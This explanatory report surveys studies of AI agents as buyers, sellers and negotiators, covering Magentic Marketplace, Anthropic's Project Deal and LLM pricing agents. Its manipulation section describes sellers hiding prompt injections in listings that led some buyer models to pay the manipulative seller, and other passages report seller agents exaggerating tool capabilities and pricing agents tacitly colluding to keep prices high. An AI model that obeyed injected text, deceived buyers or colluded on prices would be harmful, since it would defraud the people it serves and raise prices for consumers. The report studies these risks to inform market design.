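| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | Over 110 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |

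The figure of 1,100 for GPT-5 comes from the post's chart and is consistent with the 44% fall in the paper, although the post's text gives 1,400. GPT-5 was the best buyer and GPT-4o the worst with short lists, but the chart shows GPT-4o ahead of GPT-5 with longer ones.

The longer list did not force an assistant to buy worse food, because the assistant could have ignored everything after the third result. Microsoft's team suspects that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the assistant's context (the text it can take into account at once) and bring in poor proposals early. Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Contacting more businesses did not solve the problem, since Gemini sent by far the most messages and still lost about a fifth of its welfare.

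One possible remedy is to show fewer results. The number of results is the only market rule that the researchers varied directly, and short lists clearly performed better. But the design of the synthetic market favours short lists. The researchers built a set of candidate businesses around each customer's request, and the market sizes imply three per customer, so a limit of three matched the number of serious candidates. A real platform would not know that number in advance. Short lists would also give whoever ranks the results more power over which businesses get any customers.

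### Sellers who manipulate buying agents

The researchers also let sellers put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or thousands of satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive sellers used prompt injection, which means hiding text in the description that looks like an instruction to the buying agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally resisted them too, though strong prompt injections had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and the smaller Qwen3 model were much more vulnerable, and prompt injections often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative seller.

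Measuring only how often a sales claim works can hide how much more it leads the customer to pay. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) gave models pairs of closely matched products, added a sales claim to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of claim looked equally strong, each winning at least 95% of choices. But the price premiums that offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. The models included GPT-4o and other older systems. A claim such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" may also be useful information if it is true, so the premium measures the seller's influence, not necessarily the buyer's error.

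Claims that resemble evidence seem to sway agents more than obvious pressure does. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave a fictional brand the same specifications as a well-known one and added persuasive text to its description. Claims of authority or popularity overcame the known brand's advantage 50–73% of the time, compared with 10–13% for tactics such as artificial scarcity. So an agent that has learned to distrust pushy sellers may still believe one that cites a fake clinical trial.

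Even the strongest buyer agents of 2026 have little defence against plausible lies. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets from real Amazon and Instagram data tools, with ten tools in each. They first ran every tool on every product or account to learn which tools could answer which questions. Each tool had a seller agent whose only instruction was to get the tool selected more often by rewriting its description. The buyers were coding agents running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they saw only the descriptions.

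All five seller models in the study came to write descriptions that promised data the tools usually failed to return. Four exaggerated only mildly, and buyers still found capable tools. Sellers running Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated much more. About half of their claims had no support in the sample output they could see, and they copied the wording of successful rivals. On Amazon questions, the buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random.

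When Tang and colleagues added a sentence asking the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools return, their exaggeration became mild. But in a real market each seller writes its own agent's instructions, and a seller who profits from exaggeration has little reason to include such a sentence.

### The first proposal usually wins

The most consistent bias in Magentic, which requires no deception, is a strong preference for the first proposal received. Every model showed it except the larger Qwen3, which rarely managed to pay anyone. In the results shown in Microsoft's post, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen3 accepted the first proposal every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87% and GPT-OSS-20b in 80%. The lowest share in either trade was 60%, for GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors.

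All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 15 purchases. If so, Sonnet and Gemini differ by a single purchase, and the ranking of the models means little. The overall preference for first proposals is still far too large to be chance. The paper describes a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, but in GPT-4.1's contractor purchases, first proposals won only 4.5 times as often as third ones.

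The same frontier models showed almost no preference for the first business in a list of search results. When shown three identical businesses, they picked each about equally often. The problem therefore seems to lie in how they handle offers that arrive one after another, since they tend to pay once they have one acceptable offer instead of waiting to compare it with others.

Taking the first good offer can be sensible if waiting has a downside or the offers are alike. But Magentic's welfare measure does not penalize waiting, and the assistants had instructions to find the lowest price that met the whole request. The acceptance rates do not show how much money customers lost, because that depends on how much better the later offers were.

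An invented example shows how the habit would affect competition. Two restaurants serve Alice's dish with the right amenities. The first replies in one second and charges $14, and the second replies in three seconds and charges $10. Of 100 customers like Alice, 90 have assistants that take the first proposal and 10 have assistants that compare proposals. The faster restaurant gets 90 orders, and total consumer welfare is $838. If all the assistants compared proposals, the cheaper restaurant would get every order and welfare would be $1,198.

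The cheap restaurant gains nothing by cutting its price to $8, because its offer will still reach 90 of the assistants too late. If it cuts its reply time to half a second, it gets all 100 orders, and could then raise its price to $14 and still keep at least 90. The rival's best response is to reply even faster. Both restaurants end up paying for faster servers, and customers get neither better food nor lower prices.

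### Rules against the race for speed

A platform could remove the reward for speed by holding all proposals for, say, ten seconds and delivering them together. A reply after one second would then have no advantage over a reply after nine. In Magentic, this could be done by changing what the "receive" action returns, without changing the agents. Nobody seems to have published such a test, although it would be fairly simple to run the same 100 customers with and without the delay.

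Indirect evidence suggests that batching would work for capable models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 hotel choices with two or three hotels side by side, and repeated each choice with the order changed. Five models, all small, picked the first option in 88–100% of cases. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels' attributes. But the study tested the order of options on a page rather than the order in which offers arrive in a negotiation, so it does not replicate Magentic's result.

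Comparing offers also doesn't guarantee that a model buys what its user would want. Given the same hotel choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini averaged $393. Batching lets an assistant weigh price against quality, but the user still has to tell it how much more they would pay for higher quality.

Batches also need limits. A hundred proposals delivered at once might cause the same problem as long search lists, and a seller could crowd out its rivals by submitting ten versions of the same offer. A platform might allow one proposal per business, but it would then need to identify which agents belong to the same owner.

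A sealed deadline goes further than batching by hiding each proposal from the buyer and rival sellers until time is up. This could matter because early offers influence later ones. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents traded in a market where everyone could see the current best offers. The first offer pulled later ones towards it, including the opening offers of agents on the other side of the market, who had no need to match it. In such a market, a fast seller could influence the price as well as win the order. Sealing the offers would prevent this, but sellers could no longer respond to a rival's better price, and a customer with a burst pipe may not want to wait for the deadline. This rule, too, is untested in Magentic. Auctions also make arrival time less important, as in the markets studied in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), where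 agents bid for a task and the highest bid wins.

Randomised order is the easiest of the three rules to implement, but it has to be combined with batching, because a platform cannot shuffle offers that the buyer has already seen. It spreads the advantage of being first across sellers but doesn't help buyers choose better. Tang and colleagues shuffled the list of tools for every question. When the Gemini sellers' descriptions had become nearly identical, buyers took the first tool in the list 61–79% of the time. No seller had a lasting advantage, but the buyers' choices were close to random. When the descriptions still differed, the same buyers took the first tool 8–25% of the time, so they were able to compare tools by their descriptions.

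Shuffling can also hide the bias from auditors. Buecheler and colleagues point out that if the order is balanced, an agent that always takes the first of two options will choose each product half the time and look indifferent between them. An auditor therefore needs to record the position of each chosen option. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a real market for employees' belongings, the software gave agents turns at random, which should have reduced the advantage of speed, but the project did not compare this rule with others.

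*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy for a related problem, agents that inflate their descriptions of themselves. A platform recorded what agents delivered and used that record, instead of their descriptions, to steer later choices. The paper's welfare measure rose by 2.01 points. This rule helps against inflated descriptions, but a buyer who pays the first acceptable seller could still miss a better one.

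Another option is to train the agents. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller agent faced three buyers with similar opening bids and pursued the one who bid slightly more, $10.50. It never approached a buyer who had a far larger budget. After reinforcement learning, the agent treated opening bids as uninformative and tested all three buyers before choosing one. This suggests that agents can learn not to fix on an early offer. However, the trained agent was a seller, and a platform cannot rely on every customer's assistant having had such training.

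Microsoft's team also recommends that people keep control of high-stakes transactions. Asking Alice to approve the payment would give her little control if her assistant showed her only the first proposal. She would need to see several, so the assistant or the platform would again have to wait for more to arrive.

### Newer models and more realistic markets

Magentic's buyers were simple agents built on 2025 models, and the strongest models have improved considerably since. No published study seems to have repeated the first-proposal test with 2026 models. The closest evidence on newer buyers is how Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose tools in *Toolflation*. Those agents saw all the tools at once and did not negotiate, so their choices don't show whether a 2026 model would wait for a second offer.

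The original 2025 markets were also static. Assistants did not remember which restaurants had been poor choices, and restaurants could not adjust their prices or reply times after losing orders. In a repeated market, assistants might learn to wait, or restaurants might learn that replying quickly wins orders. The simulation could support both kinds of learning.

*BazaarBench* (2026) makes the goods in such tests more realistic by simulating a second-hand market with 20,367 items from a public sample of eBay listings, priced from $1 to $5,000. Its agents buy and sell for individual users, and the platform records who owns each item, its condition and what the agents have promised. Researchers can compare those records with the agents' messages and trace a safety failure to the transactions it affected. The 45 runs cover every combination of three starting markets, five models and three sets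 of instructions. The users are still simulated, however, and nobody loses money when an agent makes a bad purchase.

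## Project Deal, a real market in which agents bargained for people

In December 2025, AI agents spent a week haggling over the belongings of 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Afterwards the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic published the results of the experiment, called Project Deal, in April 2026. Unlike the simulated customers in Magentic Marketplace, these people could end up with less money or an unwanted purchase. In a part of the experiment that participants did not know about, some of them had a weaker agent than their colleagues.

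### From interview to exchange

Each participant had $100 to spend. At the end, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for that amount, plus their sales and minus their purchases. Before trading began, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins.

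The agents traded in Slack, a workplace messaging service. On its turn, an agent could use ordinary language to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. One participant, Rowan, wanted an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. Rowan's cowboy agent asked for a bike, and another agent offered an old folding bike in need of repairs for about $75. Rowan's agent offered $55, the other agent suggested $65, and they agreed.

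The agents could not consult their principals once trading began, an arrangement Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Still, 46% of the participants who answered the question said they would pay for a service like this.

### Four versions of the same market

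Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, so nobody exchanged goods on terms that a Haiku agent had negotiated.

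Random assignment matters because people who choose a better agent may also own better things. Running several markets also lets researchers compare prices for the same item. If a lamp sells for $14 through Opus in one market and $11 through Haiku in another, the lamp's quality cannot explain the difference.

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. The intervals are approximations derived from Anthropic's estimates and p-values, not Anthropic's own figures.

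| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | +0.8 to +3.3 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 | −0.2 to +13.5 |
| Price a seller receives | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.26 to +$5.10 |
| Price a buyer pays | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.42 to −$0.48 |

The average item sold for $20.05, so the better model was worth about 12–13% of the price to a buyer or seller, though the intervals around these estimates range from almost nothing to about a quarter of the price. In a narrower comparison of 44 items that sold through Opus in one mixed market and through Haiku in the other, Opus sellers received $3.64 more (p = 0.011).

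Some of the advantage came from the opening price. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. In another market, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own trading partners, so its estimates may overstate the effect on prices if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Averages that ignore which items were sold are even less reliable. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but that gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two groups bought different things.

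A better price for one colleague was a worse price for another, so these gains do not make the market as a whole more valuable. More deals could add value, but Opus agents may have made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The four markets produced 782 transactions, with 186 in the real one and an average of about 199 in the three simulated ones. These totals show no sign that weaker agents reduced trade.

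### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants asked their agents to be nice because they would be trading with coworkers. Others wanted tough bargaining, and one told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who wanted tough bargaining received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who wanted tough bargaining paid 56 cents more on average, which was well within the range of chance. Tough instructions also had no significant effect on whether an item sold.

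The evidence about instructions is weaker than the evidence about models, because participants chose their own instructions and Claude then judged from the interviews which ones were aggressive. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each gave away a book, and their agents traded to find them another. The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

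### What the participants noticed

Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with their Opus deals, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378).

In the survey, people also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. People may still have had a preference too weak for a survey this small to detect.

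These participants had more information than an ordinary customer would, because they saw all four results. In a normal market, the owner of the broken folding bike would learn that it had sold for $38, but not that another agent could have sold it to the same buyer for $65, as happened in a parallel market.

This matters for market design because people cannot correct a disadvantage they do not see. Customers usually discipline a bad service by complaining or leaving. If they are content with a weak agent, its provider has little reason to improve it and could even switch them to a cheaper model without losing business. Someone who can compare results across many users, such as the platform or an auditor, would have to look for the disadvantage.

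### Limits of the experiment

The participants were volunteers from one firm who spent their employer's money and knew they would meet their trading partners. Half of the items sold for $12 or less. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A commercial seller would have more reason to exploit a weak agent, but people might supervise their agents more closely when selling a car. Every agent was a Claude model, and Anthropic sells both of the models it compared, so results from other researchers and other model families are especially important here.

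### Unequal models in controlled studies

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself as a baseline, then replaced one side with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid about 1–2% more than in the baseline, while weaker sellers received about 7–14% less.

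The second figure probably understates the harm, because it measures the sale price, while the seller's costs stay the same. If an item costs a shop $70 and normally sells for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the shop's profit almost in half, from $30 to $16.

In Project Deal, by contrast, the model mattered about equally to buyers and sellers. One possible reason is that even a weak buyer can use a retail price as a reference point, and a second-hand bike doesn't have one. The models in Zhu and colleagues' study are now old, and some of their mistakes are dated. The smaller of the two Qwen models in the main experiment exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Several buyers also revealed generous budgets when the seller asked, then accepted prices above retail.

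Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models and complicated the idea that the stronger agent wins. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. They compared the results with a game-theoretic equilibrium for the same problem.

Within one model family, the more capable buyer did better. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains from trade against a GPT-5.2 seller, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2% against the same seller. Capability predicted bargaining results poorly across families. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' flagships, whereas Google's Gemini kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Upgrading from Haiku to Opus may therefore help a user reliably, but switching between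 companies could help in one role and hurt in the other.

Weak models also made outright errors. The least capable group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the flagships. Ordinary software can prevent this by checking a deal against the principal's cost or budget before it becomes binding. The check would not help someone who gets a small profit when a better agent would have secured a large one.

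Liang and Xu also found that one kind of instruction mattered a great deal. Their prompts stated how quickly a deal lost value for each side, and this stated patience explained 90% of the variation in how agents divided the gains, among the factors that the experiment varied. Economic theory predicts such an effect. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties with full information take turns making offers, and each keeps only a fraction of a deal's value after every round of delay. If the fraction is *a* for the party that offers first and *b* for the other, the first party gets

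(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*)

of the total. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8, that is 71%. If the two swap their levels of patience, it falls to 36%, because the first party now loses more by waiting.

Telling an agent to be tough, as in Project Deal, does not give it a reason to wait. Skilled prompting may also work where casual instructions do not. Liang and Xu cite a competition of more than 180,000 negotiations in which prompting strategy was a central driver of results. Anthropic notes that its own finding is in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform. Even if everyone had the same model, the people who write the best prompts could therefore have an advantage.

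### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell people which model represents them. This costs little, and Haiku users would have learned that a stronger model existed. But people can't tell much from a model's name about how well it will sell against another company's agent. The model's record in the same role would be more useful, for example that it sells similar bikes for 12% less than the best available agent. A platform could estimate this by rerunning a sample of negotiations with a different model, as Anthropic did, but it would have to pay for the extra runs and keep the figures current.

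Disclosure to the other side is riskier. A seller who knows that the buyer has a weak agent can open with a higher price, as sellers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment took advantage of buyers who revealed their budgets. A platform could give the information to the agent's principal and withhold it from trading partners.

A second remedy is to give everyone the same agent, as in the two all-Opus markets. This removes the difference between models, but the platform has to run a frontier model for every $12 item, which might cost more than the two or three dollars at stake. One supplier would also hold both sides' private price limits, and a flaw in its model would affect every trade.

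Giving both sides the same model does not guarantee an equal split either. When models in Liang and Xu's study bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Choosing one agent for everyone could therefore favour all buyers or all sellers, and a platform that earns its fees from sellers would prefer an agent that favours them.

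The third remedy replaces haggling with a neutral mechanism that computes the price from the limits each agent reports for its principal. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $80 for a bike and the seller would accept as little as $40. A rule that splits the difference sets the price at $60, regardless of which model either side uses.

Agents can exploit this rule by misreporting their limits. If the seller's agent claims a minimum of $60, the price rises to $70. If the buyer's agent also claims a maximum of $50, there is no sale, even though both people wanted one. Stronger agents might be better at judging how far to exaggerate, so they could regain their advantage. Incentive-compatible rules remove the reason to misreport, but Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's value is private, no voluntary mechanism without a subsidy can generally ensure that every worthwhile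 trade takes place. Auctions, which Tomašev and colleagues propose for fair allocation, are easier to use when several people want the same thing, as with the ruby, than when a bike has one interested buyer.

A pricing rule also needs accurate limits, and people may not have given their agents enough information to supply them. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books after a five-minute chat with Claude, and their agents tried to predict the ranking. The agents ordered 61% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented. A longer interview might help more than a better negotiator, but it would use up some of the time that delegation is supposed to save.

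## Pricing agents that keep prices high without being told to

Sellers that post prices can gain at the expense of every buyer in the market, as long as none of them undercuts the others, whereas the stronger agents in Project Deal gained at the expense of one person at a time. Sellers who agree not to undercut each other form a cartel, which competition law forbids. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects its rivals to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, which would soon wipe out the gain.

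High prices alone therefore don't prove collusion. Two sellers might both charge too much because they have misread demand. Their customers pay as much as they would under collusion, but a newcomer could undercut these sellers and take their business, whereas colluding sellers would retaliate. Researchers disagree about whether AI pricing agents are colluding or making this kind of mistake, and the answer affects which market rules would help.

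### A market with two sellers

Most of the studies use the same kind of simulated market. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, and both set their prices at the same time in every period. Buyers choose according to the logit formula, which converts a product's price into a measure of its appeal:

appeal = e^((*a* − *p*) / *μ*)

Here *p* is the price, *a* is the product's quality and *μ* measures how different the products are. With a small *μ*, buyers switch sellers to save very little. If 100 buyers arrive and buying nothing has an appeal of 1, the first seller gets

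sales = 100 × appeal₁ / (appeal₁ + appeal₂ + 1)

profit = (*p*₁ − *c*) × sales

where *c* is the cost of one unit. The usual parameters are *a* = 2, *μ* = 0.25 and *c* = $1, which give these profits per period:

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 (competitive price) | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge $1.925 (monopoly price) | $33.75 | $33.75 |
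| First cuts to $1.66, second stays at $1.925 | $41.17 | $20.08 |

At the competitive price, neither seller can earn more in the current period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of both firms would choose. The collusion index shows where the sellers' actual profit lies between the two:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

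If both charge $1.70, each earns $30.42, so the index is (30.42 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.71.

The third row of the table shows the temptation to cheat. Cutting to $1.66 earns the first seller an extra $7.42 for one period. Suppose the second seller responds by charging the competitive price forever. The first seller then loses $11.46 in every later period, compared with what it would have earned by keeping its price high. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar earned next period. Cheating pays only if *δ* is below

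(41.17 − 33.75) / (41.17 − 22.29) = 0.39.

Studies often set the discount factor *δ* at 0.95. At that level, a single period of retaliation is enough to make the price cut unprofitable. Patient sellers who can see each other's prices can therefore sustain high prices without discussing them.

### From learning algorithms to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple algorithms can learn by trial and error to keep prices high. Each seller used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates. For every pair of prices charged in the last period, the table holds the expected long-run profit from each of the 15 prices the seller could charge next. After each period, the algorithm adjusts the estimate for the price it just charged towards the profit it made plus the discounted value of its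 best option given the new pair of prices. At first it sets prices at random, then it relies more and more on the table. It has no information about demand and cannot send messages.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and found an average index between 0.7 and 0.9. They then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and in most cases both returned to the old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the algorithm that made it more than 95% of the time. When the algorithms could not store past prices, or gave little weight to future profit, prices stayed close to the competitive level, as theory predicts. Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it, as the index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

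These algorithms learn too slowly to be an obvious threat in practice. In one typical setting they took 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 19 months for a seller that changes its price every minute, although prices began to rise much earlier.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own results from up to 100 past periods, and could leave notes for itself. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told it the demand formula, or that its rival was a computer.

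The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, running each 21 times. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both versions produced prices above the competitive level, but the first produced much higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level. A firm could write either sentence in good faith, and a regulator who read the prompt would have no reason to object.

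Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its price again. Its price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much. Writing about avoiding price wars can therefore keep prices up, though only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

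### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

The evidence that GPT-4 agents punished price cuts is weaker. After a rival cut its price by ten cents, agents given the first prompt cut theirs by about one cent in the next period, other things being equal, and agents given the second prompt cut theirs by about a fifth of a cent. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, object that such correlations cannot show punishment, because prices also move together when sellers only maximise current profit. In this market, such a seller would match 29–44% of a rival's cut.

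Tran and Yu's audit copies a running market, including the agents' memories and the random numbers they will draw, and forces a price cut in the copy. Suppose both sellers charge $1.81, and the audit makes one of them charge $1.63 in the copy. If the other seller then charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy but $1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full. The audit counts a response as punishment only if it is larger than the response of a seller maximising current profit would be, and if the cut is unprofitable.

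Only GPT-5.2 passed this test for punishment, out of nine language models that were prompted but not specially trained. It matched a 10% price cut in full when it used the prompt from Fish and colleagues. Even so, only two of its eight sessions resembled a cartel. Its average price was above the monopoly level, but its profit was only 27% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

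Some of the other models charged high prices because they misjudged the numbers, which hurts buyers but is not collusion. When Tran and Yu multiplied every money amount by ten, which should only change the units, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B went from pricing far above the monopoly level to pricing at about that level.

In another test, Tran and Yu trained copies of a very small Qwen model against different rivals. Copies trained against a rival that matched their prices learned to keep prices high but ignored cuts by others. Copies trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match its cuts, and in four of nine training runs their response was strong enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable. Either kind earned nearly the full monopoly profit when it played against itself, so nobody could have distinguished the two by their profits.

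High prices harm buyers whatever causes them, so *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this distinction as less important. But the remedy depends on the cause. A rule that hides rivals' prices might stop sellers from punishing one another, but it would not affect a seller that already ignores its rivals.

### Do laboratory duopolies overstate the problem?

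The usual experiment favours collusion because its two sellers have identical costs, use the same model and face constant demand. Real competitors differ from one another, and Keppo and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their sellers ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1, and the prompts made some patient and others short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

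| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to price data | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
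| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Most differences between sellers reduced the price, and with five sellers it fell almost to the competitive level. But a difference in model size hardly helped buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers took longer than two to coordinate but ended up with higher prices. Keppo and colleagues say that their main findings also hold for GPT-5-mini.

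Other studies suggest that the problem is not limited to one set-up. Calvano and colleagues still found an index of 0.7–0.8 when demand varied at random. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), sellers chose quantities of several products instead of prices, and divided the products among themselves. Fish and colleagues report similar results for agents bidding in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid and collusion means keeping bids low.

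Fish and colleagues also made collusion harder in the laboratory by blocking all communication except through prices. They cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models that had other channels used them to collude. Agents that negotiate with customers and suppliers will usually have such channels.

There is still little field evidence on language models, which have only recently begun to set prices. The German petrol stations described earlier used older software. Margins there rose only where every local competitor had adopted it, which fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that different kinds of algorithm coordinate poorly. The objection is therefore strong for a market with many different sellers, but much weaker for a town where two or three sellers all use the same pricing tool.

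### Sending buyers to the cheaper seller

A platform can make collusion harder by increasing the reward for breaking it. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules under which a platform shows sellers that cut their prices to more buyers.

In a simple version, the platform in the market above shows buyers only the cheaper product, or both if the prices are equal. A seller that cuts its price from $1.925 to $1.80 then earns $55.20 for one period, a gain of $21.45. Without the rule, it could gain $7.42. Retaliation has to be much harsher or last longer to deter such a cut. Johnson and colleagues found that, in theory, simple rules of this kind can greatly benefit buyers even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude.

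Their simulations with learning algorithms were less encouraging, because the sellers could adapt by taking turns. In the example, one seller could charge $1.80 while the other charged slightly more, and they could swap the next period. Each would earn an average of $27.60, well above the $22.29 they would earn by competing without the rule. Johnson and colleagues found that a platform may need rules that consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. For example, it could keep favouring the seller that cut its price first until a rival beats that price by a clear margin, so that sellers could no longer count on getting a turn.

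Such a rule gives the platform considerable power over who sells, and the platform may not want low prices. In simulations from *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023), a recommender system designed to maximise revenue led sellers to keep prices relatively high. Many platforms charge a percentage of each sale, so they have a reason to prefer that outcome. Buyers may also lose choice if the platform hides the more expensive product, and sellers may cut quality to win on price. Since the simulated sellers were learning algorithms, the rule also needs testing with language models, which might work out much faster how to take turns.

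### Limiting what sellers can see

Restricting sellers' access to rivals' prices should make collusion harder, because sellers cannot punish a price cut they do not notice. Both theory and experiment support this. In Keppo and colleagues' study, the price premium fell from 22% to 7% when one seller had less data than the other, and Calvano and colleagues' algorithms barely colluded without a memory of past prices. The US Justice Department used similar reasoning when it targeted information sharing in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords.

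Hiding prices from sellers is difficult because buyers need to see them, and sellers can usually see whatever buyers can. Even if quotes are private, a seller could get one by sending an agent that poses as a customer. The platform could hide past prices and completed sales more easily than current offers, but a seller could keep its own record of the prices it sees. Reducing only one seller's access, as Keppo and colleagues did, favours its better-informed rival, so a fair rule would have to restrict all sellers. Such a rule would still not lower the high prices set by agents like Qwen3-8B.

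### Testing and instructing the agents

A platform or regulator could instead require pricing agents to pass an audit before setting prices. The copied-market test is the best candidate so far because it shows how an agent responds when a rival cuts its price. It also caught models that the researchers had told to punish price cuts, which is a necessary check on the test.

But the auditor needs to run the same agent, with the same prompt and memory, against its actual rivals, and a firm may not want to hand over the prompt and memory. Copies of a market also don't match exactly when the agents use commercial models. When nothing had changed between two copies, OpenAI's models gave identical answers in only 23–45% of calls, compared with 94–98% for models the researchers ran themselves. This noise means an auditor needs more runs to detect the same response. An approval would also not last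 long, because a new sentence in the prompt can change an agent's prices as much as it changed GPT-4's.

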